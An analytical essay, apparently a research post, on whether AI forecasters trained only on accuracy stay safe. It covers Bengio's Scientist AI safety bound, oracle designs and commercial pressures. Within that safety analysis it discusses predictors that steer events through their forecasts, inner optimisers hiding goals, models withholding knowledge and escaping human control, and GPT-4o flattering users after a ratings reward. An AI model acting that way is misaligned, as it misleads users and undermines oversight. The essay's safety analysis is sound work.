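Q(y | x) is the probability that the predictor gives to y when x is true, and σy is the event y becomes after the reshuffling σ. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every predictor Q. A training process is consequence-invariant if the probability of an update from one predictor to another stays the same when σ acts on both.

For example, suppose two villages are competing for a bridge, nothing in the past favours either, and the committee choosing between them will read the forecast. One reshuffling swaps the futures in which the east village wins with those in which the west village wins. A reward that adds a point to predictors that help the east village fails the test, because the point goes to different predictors after the swap. A Brier score on past events passes, because the swap doesn't change those events.

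The test is weaker where such symmetries are missing. For example, a flood with a probability of 0.30 cannot be swapped with a dry spring with a probability of 0.70. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many symmetries the predictor's questions can express, but they do not analyse this. They also say that outsiders would find it hard to test for the property from a model's behaviour, and that the exact relation between the ban and the mathematical definition is still an open question.

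The mathematical definition also seems to permit one of the usefulness rewards from the previous section. If the trainer computes a town's payoff on resolved questions, with fixed costs and an optimal decision rule, the calculation depends only on the past. But the design also requires the Bayesian posterior to be the objective's only minimum, which rules out payoff alone because many forecasts can earn the same payoff. A mixture of payoff and Brier score avoids these ties, but the basic ban may still exclude it, since a simulated town's loss is arguably a predicted consequence.

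*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that a classifier that puts double weight on one class has a preference, which is a possible reason to exclude payoff from the reward. If a trainer doubled the Brier penalty whenever the river flooded, a forecaster that believed the chance of a flood was 0.30 would do best to report about 0.46. But 0.30 remains the best report under the mixture of Brier score and payoff, so this reason doesn't apply to it. The case for accuracy alone is much stronger against rewards from live users, real profits or preferred events than against payoffs computed on settled questions.

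### Forecasts that change events

A predictor that gained nothing in training from influencing the world will still influence it once people read its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the release of a forecast as an action with effects that the predictor can estimate. The scaffold looks for a forecast q that remains correct after its own release, which they write as

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

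The symbol "do" means that the predictor assumes someone causes the release, without treating the release as evidence about anything else. In the bank example, both 0.05 and 0.99 satisfy the condition, so the scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely.

Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.60 if the dam operator does nothing and 0.10 if the operator lowers the reservoir, and the operator lowers it whenever the forecast exceeds 0.50. A forecast of 0.60 makes the true chance 0.10, and a forecast of 0.10 leaves it at 0.60. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the condition, which here is 0.50. The operator would then do nothing, and the chance of a flood would be 0.60. Giving the operator two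 forecasts would be better, 0.60 if the reservoir is left alone and 0.10 if it is lowered. The predictor's design allows this because it can answer questions about actions.

The idea of cutting the link between a forecast and its effects comes from earlier work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that a device occasionally erases before anyone reads them. The bank's depositors never see an erased answer, so the oracle's best answer is 0.05. Its best answer about the dam is 0.60, which would prompt the operator to lower the reservoir. Much of the early work on oracles was about containing a system that might already have its own goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want training that makes such goals unlikely.

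Their approach depends on the predictor being right about the effects of unreleased forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical cases accurately is an open problem.

### The safety bound

Removing the reward for steering does not prove that training will never produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that it does. They start with a harm H that the designers name, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its use raises the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit compared with a system that never answers. The bound is

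P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both definitions group predictors into bands with similar loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the Bayesian posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when predictors are randomly initialised, before any training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. The invented numbers below show how the terms combine.

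| Loss band | Dangerous per billion before training | Dangerous per billion after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| Middle | 10 | 30 | 3× |
| Low | 4 | 200 | 50× |

Here R_shell is 10 per billion and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 500 per billion. The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous share in each band by at most C_bad, and that share starts at no more than R_shell. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed C_bad times R_shell. The true probability is at most 200 per billion, and the bound is higher because it combines the worst starting share from one band with the worst increase from another.

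The bound is reassuring only if both terms are small, and Bengio and colleagues argue that they are without proving it. They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider need many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

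The argument depends heavily on the errors being independent, because a single misconception could cause all 10,000. If a predictor had learned that agreeable replies are harmless, it would misjudge all the flattering conversations. The dangerous share would then be closer to the share of predictors with that misconception, which might be one in a hundred or one in a million. A misconception that broad would also cause errors on training questions, and the design requires the trainer to give harm questions substantial weight. Narrower patterns of error are harder to catch. If 10,000 errors were spread over a trillion equally weighted training questions, with a maximum loss of 1 each, they would raise the average loss by at most 10^−8. This penalty is too small to remove such a predictor, so the argument has to rely on its rarity.

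In an appendix, the authors derive a version of the bound for a single band, in which the dangerous share is at most

exp(K + M + ln N − dΨ).

K measures how well the features that training responds to can single out dangerous predictors. M measures how much random initialisation favours them, and N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. d is the number of dimensions in which predictors in the band can differ, which is roughly the number of possible questions. Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows. If d is enormous and Ψ is not close to zero, the last term outweighs the others. The paper assumes a positive Ψ, but notes that dangerous patterns can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little effect on loss. A shared misconception that training questions rarely touch would be an example.

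The argument also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, but small risks can add up across answers. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09, and their effects added, the total increase would be 4.5. That would raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 48%, even though each answer stayed below a threshold of 0.1.

Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest trying to refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. A search that found none would not prove the claim. The search would also be hard at the low loss of a trained predictor, where it matters most, because randomly initialised predictors almost never have a loss that low.

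### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Accuracy-only training might still produce a predictor with goals. Researchers call a goal-seeking process that forms inside a trained model an inner optimiser. It could give accurate answers during training and pursue something else later. In a forum discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the best predictor of the data is likely to choose its outputs for the effects they will have, because this kind of reasoning is so general. The other side replies that developers build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, not by asking a ready-made agent to forecast.

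In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues were more hopeful about prediction than about other training goals because a prediction objective is simple, which they argued makes the trained model more likely to pursue that objective and nothing else. They proposed getting useful work from a predictive model by asking what it would expect to observe under chosen conditions.

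Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound covers inner optimisers whatever causes their errors, because an inner optimiser that causes serious harm must produce the same rare pattern of wrong safety judgments as any other dangerous predictor. The dispute is then about the size of C_bad. If training favours models that plan, and those models are dangerous more often, training will raise the dangerous share even if it never rewards consequences. Bengio and colleagues propose a test that compares predictors with equal loss and checks whether the signals that guide training also predict dangerous behaviour. They report no results, and the claim that C_bad is small remains a conjecture until someone runs such tests.

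Another worry is that a model's answers may leave out something it has learned, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor that forecasts what a camera will show. If somebody tampers with the camera, the predictor can correctly forecast an image that misrepresents the scene. Forecasting questions have the same weakness. If a flood question is resolved using a river gauge, training rewards the model for predicting the gauge's reading, even if the gauge is broken.

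Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by separating claims from facts and by requiring reasons in words. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. Training penalises stated reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. Bengio argued in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

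Withholding knowledge is safe as long as it shows up as uncertainty, because the scaffold can then decline to answer. But a confident wrong answer about harm would get past the guardrail. The paper shows that confident errors become rare with enough computation, but the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the Bayesian posterior on the questions people ask. The paper also concedes that a model could hold knowledge it cannot put into words.

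### What the case leaves out

Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would cover only the predictor's own hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and more capable agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also exclude interactions between several predictors and datasets built to produce harmful forecasts. The designers have to specify the harm, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how to do that well. An honest predictor can also miss a danger if its data contain too little evidence of it.

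An accurate predictor would help people with bad aims as well as good ones. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that developers will have to restrict access, for example by refusing questions about what an expert would do in the user's position. LawZero says the predictor does not care about moral principles, although it can estimate whether an action would violate one.

The exclusion of agents is the most serious limitation, because turning a predictor into an agent takes little work. A program can list possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the best one. When Wiblin raised this criticism in an interview for 80,000 Hours, Bengio replied that he intends to build such an agent while preserving the safety guarantees.

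He also described the main difficulty. A program that searches hard for good actions will find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor badly underestimated the harm of one action in a thousand, a search through a million actions would include about a thousand such errors and might well choose one of them. Bengio's remedy is to have the predictor estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the system can reject questions it cannot answer well. The 2026 theorem does not cover this arrangement.

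Independent critics had raised related doubts before the theorem appeared. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argued that the proposal neglects the consequences of its own success and would run into the same alignment failures as agents. It also predicted that the training method would fall short in both practice and theory. Wiblin reported in the introduction to his interview that critics also fear the system will arrive too late, because leading AI models are improving quickly and matching them is expensive. The 2026 paper answers some of the theoretical doubts by stating its assumptions precisely, but not the practical ones.

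### From the proposal to a trained forecaster

Existing forecasters trained on resolved questions have a similar aim to the Scientist AI predictor, but the two differ in where training starts and what it uses.

| | Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | Scientist AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An existing language model | A randomly initialised network |
| Training data | Questions with known results, plus earlier news | A broad record of facts and attributed claims |
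| Training signal | The score of each sampled forecast | A loss with the Bayesian posterior as its only minimum |
| Reasoning | Training reinforces whatever reasoning precedes a good score | The predictor estimates the probability of each stated reason |
| Evidence so far | Several trained models | No trained system reported |

The safety argument depends most on the model that training starts from. An existing language model has already learned to imitate people, and usually to please them. Training it further on accuracy does not reward it for the consequences of its predictions, but it does not undo the earlier training. The bound also starts from the share of dangerous predictors among random networks, and a language model is not a random network. A developer would therefore need to show more than that training on resolved questions satisfies consequence invariance.

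Bengio and colleagues set requirements for contextualization but do not give a finished algorithm, and they have not tested whether their predictor would match the abilities of ordinary language models. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a smaller experiment that could be run in the meantime, in which researchers fine-tune an existing language model with their objective and contextualized data, then compare its safety and accuracy with those of other models. Their safety argument would not cover the resulting model, but the comparison could show whether the training signal makes a measurable difference.

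## The case that pressure will erode accuracy-only training

A developer could fully agree with rewarding only accuracy and still stop doing it later. Adding a term for profit or user ratings to an existing reward takes little work. People who doubt that accuracy-only training can last argue that competition will push companies to add one, and the general form of this argument is older than AI forecasting. Competition has already led AI developers to drop other voluntary pledges.

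### Why advisers might become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be safe if it worked the way Google Maps does. By a "tool" he meant an AI that calculates which action scores best and displays the result. An "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the best action. Gwern Branwen replied in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools because they would be more profitable and more intelligent.

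His argument begins with what people want. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which stock to buy. Likewise, the council in the flood example wants the goods to stay dry, and the forecast is only a means to that.

People also slow a system down. Suppose a forecaster needs ten minutes to produce a probability and a trader needs another ten to approve the bet. Making the forecaster instant would cut the total from twenty minutes to ten, so speeding up the forecaster can at most double the system's speed, a limit known as Amdahl's law. But if the forecaster already takes one minute, removing the trader cuts the total from eleven minutes to one. So a company gains more from removing the person as the AI gets faster.

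People don't necessarily catch the system's mistakes either. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first the grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's claim about intelligence is less obvious. He argues that a system predicts better if it can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what to learn from next. In a short proof, he notes that an agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. He also cites AlphaGo, which learned to predict the moves of human Go players and then improved from professional to superhuman strength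 by playing to win against itself.

His closest parallel to forecasting is YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It moved to reinforcement learning, which takes account of what happens after the recommendation. In a 2019 talk, the project's lead author called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state", whereas the old one had recommended familiar content.

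Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a tool, and calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Google earns money from user traffic and advertising, and he assumes that the company constantly tests versions of Maps on its users and keeps whatever raises usage. Drivers follow the directions, which changes road traffic, and the results feed back into the next version.

Finally, if even a few firms or armies use agents and do better, their rivals must copy them or lose. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down, but he expects the pressure to persist. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, likewise argues that today's developers build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

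### How much of this concerns the reward

Gwern's "agent" both takes actions, such as searching the web, and is rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. A forecaster can have either property without the other, so one trained only for accuracy can still search.

Much of the argument is for letting forecasters take actions, which doesn't require changing the reward. A forecaster that decides which articles to read and how long to think gets the advantage that Gwern describes, even if the trainer scores only its final probability. The slowness of human traders is no reason to change the reward either, because a written rule can immediately turn a probability into a bet. AlphaGo is a poor guide to training forecasters because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and see where each move leads, while a forecaster can't replay last spring to see what would have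 happened if a reservoir had been lowered.

Other critics think that Gwern underrates prediction. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Some computer scientists add that most of the work of training language models is prediction on fixed data. By one estimate, it took 99.9% of the computation that went into GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the training that turned the predictor into a chatbot added little. But this does little to protect accuracy-only training, because people's ratings entered the reward during that later training. A developer can therefore change what a model pursues with a small fraction of the computation used to build it.

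The YouTube case is harder to answer because the company replaced a system trained on prediction with one trained on what followed its recommendations, which did better commercially. The improvement came from influencing viewers, which accuracy-only training is meant to prevent. But YouTube both predicts and sells viewers' behaviour, whereas someone who buys a flood forecast doesn't control the river. How far the comparison applies to AI forecasters depends on who buys their forecasts and what those buyers want from them.

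The Google Maps case suggests that a company could also drift away from accuracy without changing the training reward. Suppose it trains two versions of a forecaster on the Brier score alone and gives each to half of its customers. One version happens to understate the probability of bad news by 0.05, more of its customers renew, and the company keeps it. For a model with a Brier score of about 0.165, the resulting gap of 0.0025 would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,000 independent questions had resolved. The difference in renewals could be clear much sooner. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection, but a company that had promised only to train on the Brier score would have kept its promise.

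### The forecasting business in 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and machines, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems came second and fifth. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that summer's cup at 15%.

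The winner was Jeffrey Liang, an individual in Texas who estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The cup has a four-month horizon and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, so it doesn't settle how AI compares with the top human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched them, because the researchers used questions that had already resolved and many admitted that answers may have leaked. The cup avoids that problem because its questions were still open.

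Several start-ups sell AI forecasts. A forecast from leading human forecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch, an American company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. When Alexander wrote, Preseen had opened its system only to invited testers. Mantic, a British company, gives its system specialised datasets that the big AI companies' models cannot easily access. It forecasts regulatory developments for a large American company and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

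Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told AFP in the same report that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers because they move fast when they think they can make money. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, said that some customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Some funds build their own forecasters. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes one developed by the hedge fund Bridgewater, which matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a public test, but did worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets. A fund with its own forecaster can reward whatever it likes in training because it has no outside customer to satisfy.

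The companies advertise trading gains more than scores. Preseen's other co-founder, Theo Summer, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Hindustan Times called it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The newspaper also reported that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which started at $100,000, had gained 6% since June.

Such gains are weak evidence of accuracy. Preseen did not make the top five in the cup, despite its founder's profits. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, said that most AI systems making money on the prediction market Polymarket are not predicting the future any better than others. He said they earn a margin by quoting prices to buyers and sellers, exploit price differences between markets, or react to news before other traders do. Trading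 profit therefore depends only partly on accuracy, and a company that uses it to sell a forecaster will be tempted to train for the other sources of profit as well.

### Which customers want accuracy

A small trader who bets on events he cannot influence is the most favorable customer for accuracy-only training. He learns the result within weeks or months, he gains nothing from flattery, and if he bets full Kelly stakes, a more accurate forecaster makes his wealth grow faster in the long run. Even a perfect forecast earns him nothing when the market price already matches the true chance, so he will want a forecaster that is good where markets are wrong. That preference affects which questions the developer trains on, but it does not reward the model for misreporting.

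Other traders care about speed. Schwarz described a hedge fund that tried to trade on changes in Bitcoin's volatility within 300 seconds of breaking news. A forecast that takes ten minutes is useless to that fund, however accurate, and nobody there has time to review forecasts. The developer could meet this demand by penalising slow answers, which would sacrifice some accuracy without rewarding the model for influencing anyone.

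Rewarding trading profit becomes more dangerous when forecasts move prices. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 contracts at $0.40 each, publishes a forecast of 60%, and sells after its subscribers push the price to $0.50. It makes $100 even if the event's true chance was 40%. FutureSearch both trades on forecasts and sells them, and other firms might do the same. That is not evidence of manipulation, but if a developer in this position used live trading profit as a reward, it would reward its model for misleading subscribers.

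Trading may also be the first source of income to run out. When Alexander asked the founder who had made nearly $2 million whether he could repeat it, the founder said no, because Kalshi offers only so much easy money and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for it. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. As they do, the profit from being slightly more accurate should shrink, and forecasting companies will have to look for customers elsewhere.

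Those customers may be harder to serve with accuracy alone. Schwarz recalled showing an early forecaster to dozens of consumers and managers, who struggled to think of anything to ask it. He said that whether an AI company cares how well its chatbot forecasts is "a business decision" that depends on whether its users care. If users mainly want advice, the company will improve the advice by whatever measure it has.

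Advice is hard to score because its results are often unknown or hard to interpret. Alexander imagines asking an AI whether to marry someone and hearing that there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years. If the person calls off the wedding, nobody will ever know whether the forecast was right. If the wedding goes ahead, the result comes years later, and couples who marry despite such a warning may differ from those who don't. After reading a draft of Alexander's post, FutureSearch added a feature for questions about what an action would cause. He likes it partly because an AI will answer such a question as the user meant it, even though nobody can reliably grade the answer. But a developer who wants to train on these questions has no result to score, while users can give a thumbs-up immediately.

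Developers can respond by training only on questions that resolve and trusting the skill to carry over to advice, which it may well do. But if a competitor trains on users' ratings of the advice itself, its customers will be happier straight away, and neither company can show whose advice was better.

Customers also resist forecasts that they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with checks on data centres. FutureSearch's gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His movement had put money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, and he openly acknowledged rejecting AI forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. But few customers are more favourable to AI forecasting than he is. A campaign or ministry that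 had staked its budget on the treaty would have had more reason to look for a forecaster with a higher number.

Some pressure favors accuracy. Public tournaments let buyers compare forecasters, and Schwarz points out that the future provides endless hard questions whose answers eventually become certain. That makes forecasting attractive to AI companies as a test of their models, even if few users ask for forecasts. He says his company could measure a new model's accuracy on past questions within 24 hours of its release. Alexander adds that accuracy could give chatbots a respectable way to state opinions on controversial subjects, because a company could defend those opinions by pointing to the chatbot's track record.

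This protection is strongest for questions that resolve soon and have public answers. It is weak for a question like whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040, which Alexander used to compare AI forecasters with a human expert. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and the expert gave between 5% and 10%. Customers would have to wait fourteen years to learn which forecast was best, so the companies would compete on price, presentation and how convincing their explanations are.

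A good public record can mislead because scores depend partly on how hard the questions are. The expected Brier score of an honest forecast is 0.25 when the chance is 0.50 but only 0.0475 when it is 0.05. A company that advertised the average score of its live forecasts could improve it by steering customers towards easy questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry about AI systems that only answer questions, and Gwern repeats it. The worry has become more practical if, as Shevlane says, the most advanced systems now formulate their own questions as well as answering them.

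### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting shows how much customers insist on accuracy when they can check a forecast within a day. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 rain forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with hourly records from nearby weather stations. The forecasts covered 42 places over 14 months.

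The same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained on only 18.0% of occasions. Most of the error came from low probabilities. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate enough to use without adjustment. Someone who should take precautions whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10% would typically have been misled by a 20% forecast, but not by a 60% one.

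People often explain this "wet bias" by saying that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so broadcasters benefit from exaggerating small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim, who consulted one of the channel's meteorologists, suggested that the cause was software. Instead of setting the probability directly, forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the numbers to match. The software seemed to treat every probability below 30% as roughly the same dry forecast. The channel's avoidance of 50% also seems to come from software. Eight days ahead, it forecast 60% 4,082 times and 50% only 95 times, and at that range its staff rarely changed what the computer produced.

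A larger study makes the commercial explanation look even weaker. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from 734 weather stations over two years. In the colder half of the year, The Weather Channel's forecasts for the next day averaged 24.8%, and it rained 21.6% of the time. CustomWeather, another commercial provider, leaned dry, which is hard to explain if pleasing the public requires a wet bias. Its forecasts, which covered the whole day and not just daytime, averaged 27.6%, and it rained 30.7% of the time. The National Weather Service's free forecasts also leaned dry, partly because it doesn't display a 0% chance and rarely displays 10%, and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

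The better lesson from the weather is that inaccuracy did the channel little harm. Bickel and colleagues found that in most cases its forecasts added no skill to those of the National Weather Service, which anyone could read for free. Yet between the two papers the channel's reach grew from 87 million households to 99 million, and its website's audience grew from over 20 million monthly users to over 41 million. People had other reasons to use it, including convenience. But if so many people tolerate errors in forecasts they can check every evening, a seller of five-year forecasts is unlikely to lose many customers over its errors.

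### Economists who want attention

Economists have clearer reasons to misreport. In *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modelled forecasters whose pay depends on two kinds of client. Regular users of forecasts check accuracy closely, while occasional users choose whoever did best last time. The forecasters all have the same information, yet in equilibrium their forecasts spread out to resemble the probability distribution of the outcome.

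Suppose ten economists agree that growth next year will be 1% with probability 0.2, 2% with probability 0.5 and 3% with probability 0.3. Those who forecast the right figure split one unit of publicity equally. If all ten say 2%, each can expect 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 units. An economist who switches to 3% can expect 0.3, because nobody else will share the credit. The incentive to switch disappears only when two economists say 1%, five say 2% and three say 3%, so that each expects 0.1. If they were paid according to squared error instead, all ten would say 2.1%, the probability-weighted average.

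The average of the ten forecasts is still 2.1%, so the group is accurate even though its members are not saying what they believe. The data in the 1997 version of *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* fit this pattern. They cover twenty years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The average forecast beat virtually every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. How far they strayed depended on their industry, and those whose wages depended most on publicity strayed furthest.

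Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed that the direction of the distortion depends on how clients reward forecasters. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences. If they want to seem well informed, and clients take their forecasts at face value, each does best to move their forecast towards what everybody already expected. Once clients recognise this, forecasters stop doing it but make vaguer forecasts.

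The contest result applies directly to AI tournaments. If two bots both believe that an event has a 0.60 chance and both say so, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of being declared the winner. If one says 0.61 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. A prize for the best Brier score is therefore not proper, even though the score itself is strictly proper. Metaculus divides its cup's prize money in proportion to points, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate, but most of the publicity still goes to the winner. A start-up that chose its model for the chance of coming first would favour one whose forecasts were somewhat too extreme.

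Evidence that forecasts are biased does not show why they are. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who is hurt more by errors in one direction. The pattern across industries is better evidence of incentives than the bias alone, but other differences between forecasters at banks and those at, say, manufacturers could also explain it.

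### OpenAI's experiment with user ratings

The most direct precedent for a language model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked helpful separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

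OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. GPT-4o was also a general assistant, and OpenAI had not promised to base its reward on accuracy. Still, the company did what the pessimists expect of a forecasting company. It added a measure of user satisfaction to a reward that had restrained the model, and noticed the damage only after release. Standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

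The quick withdrawal is only partly reassuring. OpenAI acted because users noticed the flattery and complained publicly. If an AI forecaster gave a probability of 0.17 when the evidence supported 0.22, its users would not notice the error and so would not complain.

### Pressure from researchers

Researchers with nothing to sell can also shift the target away from accuracy. Some benchmarks now rank models both by accuracy and by what they would have earned from betting. Researchers also cite profit to show that an improvement matters. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, for example, reported an estimated return of more than 10% in simulated trading in the abstract of their 2025 paper. Reporting a return after training does no harm to the model, but the risk begins when developers compare dozens of versions and release the one with the highest return.

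Return is also a noisy measure for choosing between models. Suppose a model makes 100 bets of $1 each, one of them on a contract priced at 0.05. If that bet wins, it makes a profit of $19, so even if the other 99 only break even, the model's average return is 19%. A developer comparing twenty versions of a model, each making a few long-shot bets, would probably pick one whose long shot happened to win, and versions that bet on long shots more often have more chances of a win. Over many rounds of development, this would favour forecasters that overstate small probabilities, even if every training run used a strictly proper score.

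## Whether tool-using forecasters trained on accuracy have already crossed the line

A developer who never rewards profit or ratings may still train an agent. The first language models trained to forecast from the outcomes of events read a fixed set of news articles and gave a probability. Newer ones decide what to search for, which articles to open and what to calculate, and the accuracy reward reinforces those decisions along with the final probability.

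Whether this already breaks the safeguard depends on what the safeguard should prevent. Xu and colleagues consider a system more agentic the wider its range of actions and the more each action depends on the results of earlier ones. By that measure, the newer forecasters are agents. Bengio and colleagues care more about whether training can reward a system for its effects on the world. By that test, whether the forecasters break the safeguard depends on whether their training questions have already resolved and on what their tools can reach.

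### From supplied news to research

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on 5,120 questions. The model read news from before the forecast date and wrote four separate answers to each question. The reward for each answer was the log score of its probability. Another language model, which never saw the forecasts, looked up the outcomes. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 (always answering 0.50 scores 0.25) and halved the calibration error. In this design, the model's only action is to give a probability, and the trainer chooses everything the model reads.

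OpenForecaster, a smaller model, was trained on about 52,000 questions that other language models wrote from news stories, such as who would be named chief executive of Procter & Gamble by a given date. It reads up to five passages that a separate search program picks, then gives a name and the probability that the name is right. Its reward is a version of the Brier score, plus a bonus of 1 if the name is right. The bonus is there because the Brier part rewards effort on hard questions very little. A model that has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly scores p² on average from that part, so raising the chance from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075. After training on the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero on about 40% of questions. With the bonus, the same improvement adds 0.0575. The bonus depends only on the name, so the model still scores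 best by reporting its probability honestly.

An independent developer who trained forecasters on supplied packets of news found that their accuracy stopped improving at a level that depended on how much background the packet contained. The developer then built a copy of the internet as it stood on a chosen date, which the model could search for itself. The model could search old versions of Wikipedia and a news archive. When it opened a web page, the system silently fetched an old copy from the Wayback Machine, which stores past versions of websites. The model could also write programs and look up financial data and search trends as they stood on that date.

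The developer trained DeepSeek V3.1, a mid-sized open model, for thousands of dollars. Training cost grows with the square of an attempt's length, so the main saving came from training with as few as three tool calls and testing with ten. On 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, the trained model beat much larger commercial models working with the same tools. The test was small and run by the developer, and because the tools and training questions changed along the way, it is hard to say what produced the gain. Live Metaculus competitions give some independent support. One version entered them in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, so at least some of the skill carried over to the real internet. The best systems, which combine elaborate searching with forecasts from several models, were still ahead.

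### How AlphaBet learns to research

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a public environment of this kind from 1,568 settled Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. An agent forecasts the same event on three to ten successive dates. On each date it can search the articles published by then, read one in full, or run a short program. The tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested, but every model still did worse than the market prices on the same dates. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2 and are not comparable with the scores given so far.

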